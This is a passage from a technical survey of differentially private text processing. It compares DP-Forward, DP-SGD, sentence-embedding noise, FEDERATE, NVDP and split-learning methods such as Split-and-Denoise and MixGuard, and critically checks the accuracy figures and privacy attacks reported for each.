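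DP-SGD protects labels as well as texts, so the phones also randomised their labels. Each phone kept the true label with probability 0.9, which for two classes is randomised response with ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. Du and colleagues then assumed a trusted shuffler and converted the local guarantees into central ones. The table gives accuracy at a central ε of about 1, and for SST-2 also at about 8.

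| Where the noise enters | SST-2, ε ≈ 1 | SST-2, ε ≈ 8 | IMDb, ε ≈ 1 | QQP, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 60.6% | 62.8% | 50.0% | 65.3% |
| Encoder 1 | 79.7% | 80.7% | 50.0% | 78.6% |
| Encoder 5 | 85.4% | 87.2% | 76.4% | 87.0% |
| Encoder 9 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| Final vector | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.0% | 89.9% |
| DP-SGD | 86.5% | 87.6% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| No privacy | 91.8% | 91.8% | 83.8% | 90.2% |

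DP-Forward beat DP-SGD on all three tasks when the noise was added to the final vector, by 7.7 points on QQP. With noise at the input layer, it did worse than DP-SGD on all three and no better than guessing on IMDb.

Du and colleagues say that adding noise at later layers works better because fewer weights then process noisy inputs. The fixed length of 1 probably matters too. At the input, that length is spread over 98,304 numbers, most of which describe individual words. The final vector concentrates the information relevant to the task in 768 numbers, so positive and negative reviews can lie much further apart relative to the noise. Reducing the final vector from 768 numbers to 16 raised accuracy on SST-2 only from 87.4% to 88.3% at a local ε of 8. A small change is expected because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction.

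### Whether the comparison is fair

The central ε in these results describes what the server learns if the shuffler is honest. Du and colleagues do not report the local ε behind it, but their method of accounting allows an estimate. They treat shuffled training as a long series of steps, each of which includes a given client with probability 1/N. Sampling at that rate turns a local ε into a central one of

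ln( 1 + (e^ε − 1)/N ).

SST-2 has 67,349 training texts, so a central ε of 1 corresponds to a local ε of nearly 12 in each epoch, or about 23 over all three. The reported accuracies fit this estimate, since the shuffled result of 88.7% lies between the 87.4% and 91.3% obtained with noise on the final vector at local ε of 8 and 12. For a client who does not trust the shuffler, "ε ≈ 1" therefore means a local ε in the twenties.

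A real shuffler also may not deliver the stated central ε. Under the clone argument, a local ε of 12 gives fewer than one expected clone among 67,349 clients, so almost no privacy gain is guaranteed. Gaussian noise probably does better than this general bound, because its most revealing outputs are rare. But the published figures are based on modeling the shuffler as random sampling, whereas each client takes part exactly once per epoch.

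A more serious problem is that an untrusted server can't compute updates for the layers that run on the phone, because that requires the raw text. Du and colleagues give three options. The server can leave these layers unchanged, which may reduce accuracy. A trusted party can update them, which gives up local privacy. Or the phones can compute the gradients themselves and combine them by secure aggregation, which takes substantial resources. Du and colleagues updated these layers in their experiments to improve accuracy, so the table does not show what a client and an untrusted server could achieve on their own.

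Secure aggregation would not fully solve this problem either, because it hides each client's gradient but adds no noise to the sum, and sums of gradients can leak text. The guarantee for noisy embeddings doesn't cover these gradient messages or the updated layers that are trained on raw text and then sent to every client.

The DP-SGD baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. It used batches of 32, the same as DP-Forward, although DP-SGD depends heavily on large batches. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used batches of 4,096, which at the same σ would reduce the noise in each averaged update by a factor of 128. The real gain is smaller, because larger batches include each text more often, which requires a somewhat higher σ, and leave fewer updates per epoch.

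### Accuracy above the ceiling

Du and colleagues also report results for local privacy without shuffling or label noise, which can be checked against the accuracy ceiling for Gaussian noise. They give the sensitivity as 2C, with C = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The ceiling applies because both film datasets have nearly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and because noise is added to the test inputs.

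| Local ε | Reported, SST-2 | Reported, IMDb | Ceiling with noise for sensitivity 2 | Ceiling with noise for sensitivity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 82.3% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 95.2% |

All eight results are above the ceiling for the stated sensitivity and below the ceiling for a sensitivity of 1. Chance is unlikely to explain why they exceed the first ceiling. Even on SST-2, which has only 872 test sentences, the result at ε = 4 is about six standard errors above it.

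The noise level that Du and colleagues quote supports the same conclusion. They give a variance of about 0.6 at ε = 8. With a sensitivity of 2, the standard deviation should be 1.20 and the variance 1.44. With a sensitivity of 1, the standard deviation would be exactly 0.60, so they may have reported the standard deviation as the variance.

One possible cause is the difference between removing a text and replacing it. Papers on DP-SGD often count two datasets as neighbours if one has an extra example, which gives a sensitivity of C. Local privacy has to compare two different texts, which can be 2C apart. Software written for the extra-example definition would add half the noise that local privacy requires.

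This discrepancy has not been confirmed as an error. The experiments' code is public and should show which value the experiments used. If it was 1, the actual ε for a single query was about 9 when the stated ε was 4, and about 19 when it was 8. Training texts had even weaker protection, because the phones sent a new noisy version of each text in each of three epochs. If the comparison with DP-SGD used the same noise, a stated central ε of 1 could actually be well above 10, and DP-Forward's lead might come from weaker privacy.

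### Attacks on the two systems

Du and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. In the first, membership inference, the attacker sees only the classifier's predictions and exploits models' tendency to be more confident about texts they were trained on. On SST-2, an attack based on the spread of the predicted probabilities was right 65.9% of the time without privacy protection. At a central ε of about 1, it was right 56.7% of the time against DP-SGD and 50.8% against DP-Forward with noise on the final vector, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

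The second attack, embedding inversion, tries to recover the words of a new query from its input-layer vectors. It recovered all or nearly all of the words from the model trained with DP-SGD, because DP-SGD adds no noise to queries. DP-Forward at a central ε of about 8 reduced the share of words recovered to 12–25%, depending on the dataset and attack method.

But these low figures come from adding noise at the input layer, where sentiment accuracy on SST-2 was only 62.8% at the same ε. Accuracy was good with noise on later layers, but Du and colleagues did not report inversion attacks there. They therefore did not show that any one setting was both accurate and resistant to inversion.

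The third attack does test the final vector. The attacker trained a neural network on noisy embeddings of IMDb reviews to recognise a film's genre, then applied it to SST-2. It found the right genre 68.7% of the time without privacy protection, 53.6% with DP-SGD and 27.6% with DP-Forward at a central ε of about 8. With DP-Forward, it answered "action" almost every time. Sentiment accuracy with noise in the same place was 90.6%. The noise can hide genre while preserving sentiment because training pushes favourable and unfavourable reviews far apart in the embedding but doesn't do this for genres.

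A company could train with DP-SGD and then ask customers to add noise to their queries. Du and colleagues tried this with server layers that had not been trained on noisy embeddings, and accuracy on SST-2 fell by about ten points to 77.9%.

### DP-SGD since DP-Forward

When Du and colleagues made this comparison, variants of DP-SGD had already reached 92.5% on SST-2 and 85.7% on QQP at ε = 6.7. The DP-SGD baseline in their comparison scored 87.6% on SST-2 and 84.3% on QQP at ε ≈ 8.

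Those variants started from RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, so the drop in score relative to the same model without privacy is a fairer measure than the score itself. The drop was 2.3 points on SST-2 and 6.2 on QQP, compared with less than 1.7 points on each for DP-Forward at a central ε of about 3.

More recent work has improved the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Popular optimisers such as Adam divide each update by a running average of squared gradients. Noise that averages to zero still has a positive average square, so it inflates the running average and makes the updates too small. *FIBER* (Dm, Do and colleagues, 2026) smooths the noisy gradients over time and subtracts the part of the running average that comes from the remaining noise. These corrections use only gradients that already contain noise, so they count as post-processing and do not weaken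 the privacy guarantee. Dm and colleagues report substantial improvements over other private optimisers on image and language tasks.

For larger models, the main obstacle to DP-SGD is the resources needed to compute a separate gradient for each example. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, DP-LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so only the gradients of these matrices need clipping and noise. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an option that needs even fewer resources, which is to train only the final layer. Among central differential privacy methods, this is the closest to having a server train a classifier on embeddings from a frozen encoder, and it would be a useful baseline for local methods.

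The noise harms text generation more than text classification. *JUMP* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on scientific papers with DP-LoRA and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It also ran a membership inference attack and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing.

| ε | Perplexity | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
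| 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| No privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 |

Even at ε = 20, where the formal guarantee is very weak, this attack did little better than guessing. This is good for users if stronger attacks also fail, but the guarantee does not ensure such protection.

Training a model from scratch is even harder. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how accuracy depends on computing power, privacy and model size. Google used an extended version of their method to plan VaultGemma, which it trained on 2,048 specialised chips with ε of at most 2. VaultGemma scored 51.8% on a test of school science questions, compared with 71.3% for a Gemma model of similar size trained without privacy and 51.1% for a version of GPT-2, from 2019. On trivia questions, the three models scored 11.2%, 39.8% and 6.0% respectively.

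When Google then prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages, the model never continued with the original text, either exactly or approximately. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all did so at a measurable rate. However, VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and *VaultGemma* counts each repeated sequence as a separate unit, so a person whose text appears in several places has weaker protection than ε = 2.

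## Accuracy experiments on text classification

To measure how much local noise reduces accuracy, researchers train one classifier on noisy text and another without noise, then compare their accuracy. Four studies have done this in detail with BERT and similar encoders. All four also added noise to the test inputs, so their results include the accuracy lost when a new user sends a single text.

### Noise on every token

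*Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (Qu, Kong and colleagues, 2021) applies metric privacy to each token. The phone adds noise to the 768-dimensional vectors in BERT's input layer, using the word-level mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues. It then sends either the noisy vectors or the text formed by replacing each noisy vector with its nearest token. The server runs the rest of BERT, and the labels carry no noise.

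The experiments used values of ε from 50 to 175. The average length of the noise is 15.4 units at ε = 50 and 4.4 units at ε = 175, while tokens are on average less than 2 units apart. At ε = 100, "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" became "fine abused are primitive it will slaughter us nerve".

The table gives accuracy on SST-2, the film-review sentences also used to test DP-Forward. Without noise, BERT scored 92.9%.

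| ε per unit of distance | Tokens unchanged after noise and lookup | Accuracy, phone sends text | Accuracy, phone sends vectors | Vectors, after further pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5% | 49.2% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| 75 | 10.8% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| 100 | 34.0% | 70.3% | 53.0% | 70.4% |
| 125 | 63.5% | 83.6% | 56.1% | 78.1% |
| 150 | 85.0% | 89.7% | 56.7% | 84.0% |
| 175 | 95.1% | 91.5% | 59.8% | 86.9% |

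When the phone sent text, accuracy came close to the noise-free score only if the noise left most tokens unchanged. The formal guarantee is very weak throughout. At ε = 100, it allows the odds between two tokens one unit apart to change by a factor of about 10⁴³.

The noisy vectors contain at least as much information as the text, because the phone computes the text from them. But BERT did much worse with the vectors, probably because its training data had included nothing like them. Qu and colleagues therefore continued BERT's pretraining on public books and Wikipedia with the same noise added. In ordinary pretraining, BERT learns to predict masked words. The most useful variant trained it to predict the original masked word from the noisy vectors around it.

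At ε = 100, this extra training raised accuracy on SST-2 from 53.0% to 70.4%. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, it raised accuracy from 63.2%, the score for always answering "no", to 77.9%. BERT scored 91.1% on QQP without noise. The extra training did not reduce privacy, because it used only public text and left the phone's part of the model unchanged.

The phone's part was deliberately left unchanged because, in pilot experiments, a trainable input layer learned to produce vectors that the noise rarely turned into another token. This helps accuracy but also makes the tokens easier to recover at the same ε.

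Qu and colleagues also tried adding noise to a single vector for the whole sequence, with the encoder frozen. Even at ε = 175, accuracy fell by 30 points, so they did not pursue this approach.

### Noise on one short vector per sentence

Before DP-Forward, Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy*, got much better results from whole-sentence noise by shortening the vector first:

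1. The phone runs BERT to get a sentence embedding of 768 numbers.
2. A trained linear map reduces it to 16 numbers, which the phone rescales to length 1.
3. The phone adds noise and sends the result.
4. The server uses a second trained map to restore 768 numbers, then runs the classifier.

The experiments compared two kinds of noise. In the first, the phone adds multivariate Laplace noise to the vector and rescales it back to length 1. The second, the Purkayastha mechanism, samples a new point directly on the sphere, with a probability density that falls as e^(−ε·angle), where the angle is measured from the true vector.

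At ε = 10, accuracy on SST-2 was 92.1% with Laplace noise and 92.4% with the Purkayastha mechanism, compared with 93.4% without noise. On IMDb reviews, the two methods scored 87.9% and 87.8%, compared with 89.1% without noise. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, Laplace noise scored 90.5%, while the Purkayastha mechanism matched the 90.8% scored without noise.

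This ε of 10 refers to metric privacy for a whole sentence, so it has to be multiplied by a distance to give the privacy loss. Two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart in a straight line, the distance used for Laplace noise, and at most π apart in angle, the distance used for the Purkayastha mechanism. The privacy loss from one noisy vector can therefore reach 20 with Laplace noise and 31 with the Purkayastha mechanism. Training used each sentence three times with fresh noise, which raises these limits to 60 and 94. To give a single vector ordinary local privacy at ε = 10, the phone would have to run the Laplace mechanism at ε = 5 and the Purkayastha mechanism at about 3.2.

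Metric privacy gives stronger protection to inputs that are closer together, but the distance is measured after the trained map, and training pushes sentences with different labels apart. Sentences with similar wording therefore may not get the stronger protection.

The experiments above also left the labels unprotected. When Du and colleagues applied randomised response to the labels and used ε = 8 for the sentences, accuracy fell by a further 1 to 19 points, depending on the task and the ε used for the labels.

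Reducing the vector's dimension matters far more here than it did with DP-Forward's Gaussian noise, because multivariate Laplace noise in m dimensions has a standard deviation of √(m + 1)/ε along any direction. The table compares the reported accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 10 with the best possible accuracy if the two classes were at opposite points of the sphere.

| Numbers in the vector | Noise along one direction | Ceiling | Reported accuracy |
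|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 99% | 92.1% |
| 64 | 0.81 | 89% | 83.3% |
| 256 | 1.60 | 73% | 67.9% |
| 768 | 2.77 | 64% | 55.2% |

The reported results are below the ceiling at every size, so they are consistent with the stated noise. Du and colleagues warn that using fewer than about 10 numbers noticeably reduced accuracy on a few of the more complicated tasks, even without noise.

As with DP-Forward, the high accuracy depends on training that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover, because the researchers also updated the parts of the model that run on the phone, here BERT and the first map.

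### Noise combined with adversarial training

FEDERATE avoids that problem by training its encoder on public text. It also gives the strictest guarantee of the four systems, ordinary ε-local differential privacy between any two texts. Maheshwari and colleagues combined Laplace noise with an adversary like CAPE's, which in FEDERATE tries to guess the writer's race or gender.

The experiments used 200,000 tweets with positive or negative sentiment and 393,423 online biographies from 28 occupations. The private attribute was gender for the biographies and race for the tweets, where race was inferred from the use of African American or Standard American English. The encoder consisted of a few trainable layers on top of existing embeddings, which came from BERT for the biographies and from DeepMoji, an older encoder, for the tweets.

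In the table, leakage is how often a separately trained classifier guesses the private attribute correctly from the vector. The fairness gap for tweets is the difference between the two groups in the share of positive tweets that the classifier recognises. For biographies, it is a similar difference between men and women, combined over all occupations.

| | Tweets: accuracy | Leakage | Fairness gap | Biographies: accuracy | Leakage | Fairness gap |
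|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 72.1% | 86.6% | 26.3 | 79.3% | 75.9% | 15.9 |
| Noise only | 71.5% | 66.3% | 21.2 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 13.9 |
| Adversary only | 75.2% | 88.1% | 5.0 | 79.0% | 69.5% | 13.1 |
| FEDERATE (both) | 75.2% | 61.7% | 1.8 | 77.8% | 56.9% | 11.0 |

On the tweets, adversarial training alone made the classifier much fairer but left race as easy to recover as before. Noise alone reduced leakage but did little for fairness. Combining the two gave better fairness and lower leakage than either method alone.

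FEDERATE classified tweets more accurately than the unprotected classifier. The researchers had skewed the training data so that 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English, while the test data were balanced. The unprotected classifier could therefore learn to use dialect as a shortcut, which failed in the test, and FEDERATE's adversary discouraged this. The classifier with the adversary but no noise is a fairer baseline, and it did as well as FEDERATE, so the result does not show that noise improves accuracy.

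These results use ε values between 8 and 20, chosen for fairness from the settings with nearly the best accuracy. A breakdown by ε shows that noise reduces accuracy much more with 28 classes than with two.

| ε | Tweets, 2 classes | Biographies, 28 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| 12 | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| 16 | 75.6% | 77.9% |

A simple calculation shows why tasks with more classes need a larger ε. Suppose the encoder always identifies the correct class and puts the vector's whole weight on one coordinate. With two classes, it can use +1 and −1 on the same coordinate, and the server recovers the correct class 99% of the time at ε = 8. With 28 equally common classes and one coordinate for each, the server has to pick the largest of 28 noisy numbers. It is right about 70% of the time at ε = 8 and 99% at ε = 16.

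### Noise that the model learns

In the systems above, the designer fixes the amount of noise in advance. In *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, El Zein and Henderson (2026) let the model learn it. Their system, NVDP, adds a layer after BERT that turns each token's vector into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, plus a weight. The phone draws a random vector from each distribution, draws random weights, and sends the vectors and weights to the server.

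Training minimises the classifier's error plus two penalties that grow as the distributions move away from a fixed distribution that contains no information about the text. The model therefore learns to add noise wherever noise does little harm to classification. El Zein and Henderson also removed a connection that would have let BERT's original vectors bypass the noise.

They measure privacy by the Rényi divergence between the output distributions Q and Q′ of two texts,

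D_λ(Q‖Q′) = (1/(λ − 1)) · log E[(Q/Q′)^(λ−1)],

where E is the average over outputs drawn from Q. As λ approaches 1, this becomes the average privacy loss. As λ grows without limit, it becomes the largest possible loss, which is what ordinary ε bounds. El Zein and Henderson use λ = 1.1, so their figure is close to an average and gives little weight to rare, revealing outputs.

They also convert the divergences into Bayesian differential privacy, which compares the output for one text with the output for a random text from the same kind of data. This protects typical texts but gives a weaker guarantee for unusual ones.

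On SST-2, NVDP scored 91.7%, compared with 92.9% for BERT without noise. NVDP's largest Rényi divergence was 0.19 and its Bayesian ε was 10.9, at δ = 0.00001. On QNLI, NVDP scored 89.5% and BERT scored 89.0%. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, NVDP scored 64.8% and BERT scored 65.9%.

El Zein and Henderson obtained these privacy figures by calculating the divergence for every pair of texts in the test set and reporting the largest. The method does not limit the divergence for pairs outside that set, so the figures are not proven to hold for other texts. Even if 0.19 held for all texts, the standard conversion from λ = 1.1 would give an ordinary ε of about 115 at the same δ.

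The Bayesian ε is also hard to interpret. With the strongest noise, the classifier's accuracy on SST-2 was only 49.9%, yet the Bayesian ε was still 10.4. Most of that value seems to come from the conversion, since ln(1/δ) divided by 1.1 is 10.5.

The reported accuracy is also too high for the reported divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how well anyone can tell two distributions apart, a largest divergence of 0.19 allows at most about 65% accuracy on two balanced classes. A simpler system in the paper, which adds fixed Gaussian noise to one vector per text, has the same problem. Its largest divergence of 2.30 allows 84.7%, but it scored 91.3%. Code that averaged the divergence over coordinates instead of summing it would produce such a mismatch, though the published figures aren't enough to identify the actual cause.

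### The results side by side

An ε for a token is not comparable to an ε for a sentence. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) therefore proposes running the same attack on every text-rewriting method and comparing how well the attacker can tell the outputs apart.

The table below groups results by the kind of guarantee. Its DP-BART results come from *With Privacy, Size Matters* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025). DP-BART adds noise to an encoder's output and generates a new text from the noisy output. FEDERATE's noise-free score comes from the version with only the adversary.

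| Guarantee | Study | Where the noise enters | Dataset | ε | Accuracy | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, metric | Qu and colleagues, after pretraining | Input vectors | SST-2 | 100 × distance | 70.4% | 92.9% |
| One token, metric | Qu and colleagues, after pretraining | Input vectors | QQP | 100 × distance | 77.9% | 91.1% |
| One sentence, metric | Du and colleagues, Laplace noise | Sentence vector of 16 numbers | SST-2 | 10 × distance | 92.1% | 93.4% |
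| Whole text | Maheshwari and colleagues | Final vector | Tweets | 8 | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Whole text | Maheshwari and colleagues | Final vector | Biographies | 8 | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Whole text | Meisenbacher and Matthes, DP-BART | Encoder output | News, 4 topics | 500 | 57.7% | 94.5% |
| Measured on test texts only | El Zein and Henderson | Each token's final vector | SST-2 | 10.9 (Bayesian) | 91.7% | 92.9% |

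The best results come from adding noise late, to a vector that training has already fitted to the task. DP-Forward reports the same pattern in a more controlled test, which changed only the layer that received the noise.

Narrowing the privacy guarantee can also improve accuracy. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the guarantee only to pairs of inputs within a chosen distance of each other. In its tests on fixed embeddings at ε = 2, smaller distances generally gave higher accuracy.

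### More data helps only a little

Meisenbacher and Matthes trained classifiers on between 10% and 100% of several large datasets. With DP-BART at ε = 500, using all 120,000 news articles instead of a tenth of them raised accuracy from 53.0% to 57.7%. Accuracy without noise also rose, so the gap between the two shrank only from 39.3 points to 36.8. On MNLI, a set of 393,000 sentence pairs used to test whether one sentence follows from the other, the gap shrank from 26.2 points to 23.0.

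One reason for the small gain is that the test texts were noisy as well, which limits accuracy however large the training set is.

How the data are spread across clients can matter more than the amount. In *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026), clients add noise to prototypes, each a typical embedding for one class. On the same news dataset at ε = 1, accuracy was 90.2% when clients had similar mixes of topics and 37.0% when the mixes were very different. Uneven data make learning harder even without noise, so the noise explains only part of that drop.

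*STAMP* gives words different privacy budgets to improve accuracy. It sorts them into groups by how sensitive they are and how much they matter to the task. A harmless but useful word gets four times the ε of a sensitive word that the task doesn't need. On Yelp reviews, news articles and questions about Wikipedia passages, this gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than equal budgets. The privacy guarantee covers only swaps between words in the same group, so it doesn't cover whether a word was a name.

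### Comparisons with methods that have no guarantee

*On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) compared rewriting text with differentially private noise to filling in sentences without it. The methods without a formal privacy guarantee kept the text more useful, but they did not resist attacks better than the differentially private ones.

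*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) compared two private rewriting methods with a language model prompted to remove identifying details. It used five datasets, including court cases and medical exam questions, and ε values of 100 and 500. Lowering ε generally improved privacy but made the text much less useful. On the court cases, the private methods protected people about as well as the language model or slightly better, but kept less of the useful content.

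Some published results look far better than these and need checking. *Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports almost no loss of accuracy on SST-2 and news topics down to ε = 0.01 per word. The accuracy held up because the method left most words unchanged. On Yelp reviews, it kept 70.5% of words at ε = 0.05, compared with 70.6% with no noise. Under a true word-level guarantee at that ε, it could return the right word at most about 1.05 times as often as always guessing the most common word would.

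### Why sentiment and topic are easy tests

Reviews are easy to classify as favourable or unfavourable because the label is only one bit and reviewers usually express it several times. News topics are almost as easy, since a few words such as "striker" or "shares" can reveal the topic. Noise can therefore destroy most of the information in a text without reducing accuracy much on these tasks.

Uneven classes can also inflate accuracy. With DP-BART at ε = 500, Meisenbacher and Matthes measured 94.4% accuracy at predicting whether Trustpilot reviews were positive. Their trade-off scores imply that always answering "positive" would have been right about 96.4% of the time. On Yelp, DP-BART scored 83.2%, while the same constant answer would have scored about 88.7%. Their trade-off scores correct for this, but a reader who looked only at accuracy would think that the classifier had learned to tell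 positive reviews from negative ones.

Du and colleagues lost almost no accuracy on QNLI, a harder task. But the phone's encoder had been trained on that task and did most of the classification before adding noise, so the 16 numbers mainly had to convey a yes or a no. The same vectors may be useless for other tasks. As with DP-Forward, noisy sentiment vectors did not reveal a film's genre, so a company that wanted to reuse its customers' vectors for a second task might have to collect new ones.

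These experiments suggest that a seller could learn whether customers are satisfied with the knee brace. They don't test whether the seller could also learn that the strap breaks.

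## Experiments with large language models split between client and server

A seller who wants only a positive or negative label can work with one noisy vector per review, but a customer who asks a language model to draft a complaint about the knee brace needs the vectors to preserve much more of the text, because the letter has to mention the strap. A large language model is also too big for most phones, so researchers use split learning, in which the phone runs a small part of the model and the server runs the rest.

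### What the client sends

The phone may run only the embedding layer, which is a table that turns each token into a vector, or it may also run the first few transformer blocks. Either way, it sends one vector per token instead of one per text. Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *VFLAIR-LLM* that splitting Llama 3 70B between two machines slowed it from 9.7 to 7.0 tokens per second.

Training requires more messages. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two layouts. In a two-part split, the client sends its vectors and labels, and the server computes the error and returns gradients. In a U-shaped split, the client also holds the last layers and computes the error itself. This keeps the labels on the client but doubles the network traffic.

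A language model learns to predict the next token, so its labels are the training text shifted by one position. A client that sends the labels to the server therefore reveals the text, no matter how much noise it adds to the vectors.

Even when the labels stay on the phone, the gradients can leak text, and the server may have its own copy of the last layers, which it can use to turn its output into predicted tokens. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* that training improves these predictions. Noise strong enough to make them fail would also make the training fail.

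### The budget for a 500-token prompt

If the phone gives each token ordinary local differential privacy at ε = 1, the bound for a whole 500-token prompt is ε = 500, because two prompts may differ at every position. That bound lets the odds between two prompts change by a factor of about 10²¹⁷. Keeping the total at 10 would require ε = 0.02 per token, and one vector could then change the odds between two tokens by only about 2%.

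With metric privacy at ε = 100 per unit of distance, if two 500-token prompts differ by one unit at every token, the bound on privacy loss is 500 × 100 × 1 = 50,000.

Gaussian noise scales better with prompt length. If each token's vector can move by at most S, a 500-token prompt can move by at most S√500, so protecting the whole prompt takes about 22 times the noise needed for one token.

The reply also uses up privacy budget if the phone picks each new token and sends its vector back. A 300-token reply then brings the total to 800 vectors. The phone should reuse the noisy vectors it has already sent instead of resending the prompt with fresh noise.

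### Split-and-Denoise

Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Split-and-Denoise*, try to recover accuracy by removing noise on the phone after the server has done its work:

1. The phone looks up the vector for each token.
2. It adds multivariate Laplace noise to each vector, then shortens any result that is longer than the longest vector in the table.
3. The server runs the rest of the model and returns one embedding for the whole text.
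4. A second model on the phone, the denoiser, takes the returned embedding, the noisy token vectors and the noise itself, and produces a corrected embedding.
5. The phone uses the corrected embedding in its own classifier.

The guarantee is metric privacy for each token. The proof is the one for noisy word vectors, and shortening the result is post-processing.

Denoising does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the server sees only the output of step 2. The server trains the denoiser on public text with simulated noise and sends it to the phone, so the denoiser contains no information about the user. But step 4 uses the raw text, so the post-processing rule does not cover the corrected embedding. That embedding and any classifier trained on such embeddings must therefore stay on the phone.

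The accuracy ceiling for noisy inputs does not apply here either, because it limits only what can be computed from the noisy vectors. Mai and colleagues also prove a minimum error for any unbiased denoiser run by the server. But at ε = 100 and a distance of one unit, that minimum is practically zero, so the proof doesn't show that a server would denoise badly.

Training the denoisers on nearly 100,000 texts from 20 public datasets took between 3 and 30 hours on one graphics processor. The experiments then tested versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 with 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two questions or two news sentences mean the same thing (QQP and MRPC), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

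| Task | Always giving the most common answer | BERT Base, ε = 100 | BERT Base, no noise | T5 Base, ε = 0.01 | T5 Base, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | about 69% | 68.8% | 75.1% | 70% | 73% |
| QQP | about 63% | 66.7% | 72.8% | 67% | 72% |
| MRPC | about 68% | 68.9% | 74.2% | 69% | 71% |
| RTE | about 53% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 58% | 63% |

Mai and colleagues report average losses of 4–5% from noise, but even without noise, their classifiers were only a few points better than always giving the same answer, partly because the language models had not been fine-tuned for the tasks. On CoLA and MRPC, the noise removed nearly all of that small advantage.

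AUC is a better measure. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On QQP with BERT Base at ε = 100, Split-and-Denoise scored 0.675, while three methods without a denoiser on the phone scored between 0.513 and 0.535. Split-and-Denoise therefore preserves some information that the others lose.

That information may not come from the server. For T5 at ε = 0.1 or less, Mai and colleagues estimate that a noisy vector shares almost no information with the original token. If so, the server's answer is nearly independent of the text, yet AUC on RTE reached 0.611 with T5 Base. The denoiser has six transformer layers and receives enough to reconstruct the raw vectors, so it could be encoding the text on its own. The system should therefore be compared with a small model that runs entirely on the phone.

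The attack results are also hard to reconcile with earlier measurements. Qu and colleagues found that at ε = 175, 95% of BERT's tokens were nearest to their own noisy vectors. Mai and colleagues used the same nearest-token lookup to attack BERT models and recovered fewer than 1% of tokens at every ε up to 500. At ε = 500, the noise is only about 1.5 units long and is spread over 768 directions, so the lookup should recover almost every token.

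At ε = 500, the rival methods also did little better than guessing, although noise that weak should hardly affect them. Both results would make sense if the code added much more noise than the formula prescribes. In that case, users would have more protection than the stated ε implies, and the reported accuracy would correspond to a smaller ε. The code is public, so a reader could check how much noise it adds.

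*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later tested Split-and-Denoise on two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2-1B. They scored 30.9% and 69.1% on CoLA, 49.1% and 50.9% on SST-2, and 52.9% and 47.1% on RTE. Each pair adds up to 100%, which would happen if each model gave the same answer to every question in a task and the two models chose opposite answers. The test was partly unfair because it applied the method during fine-tuning, whereas Mai and colleagues designed it for a frozen model. The noise also barely reduced the success of an inversion attack on SST-2, so it was probably too weak to explain the poor scores by itself.

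### Secret transformations instead of noise

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 drop the differential privacy guarantee or replace it with a looser one. The client transforms its vectors in a way that it can reverse but the server supposedly can't. In their designers' tests, these designs are more accurate than adding noise. But the evidence that they protect privacy is that particular attacks failed, which doesn't limit what a better attack could recover.

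MixGuard, by Chen and colleagues, hides the vectors of a private text by mixing them with vectors of decoy texts. For example, if h is a private vector and u is a decoy, the phone could send 3h + 2u and 2h + 2u, whose difference is h. If the server's layers were linear, subtracting its second answer from its first would give exactly its answer for h. Real layers are not linear, so the phone corrects the result with a small model trained on public text. It also scrambles the messages with a secret matrix, inserts secret random tokens into the text, and adds noise to the gradients.

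On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 45.5% after training with MixGuard and 46.9% after ordinary training. An attack on the transmitted vectors scored 0.042 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the original text, down from 0.760. An attack on the gradients still scored 0.303, down from 0.743. MixGuard tripled the computing time per text and increased the traffic fivefold.

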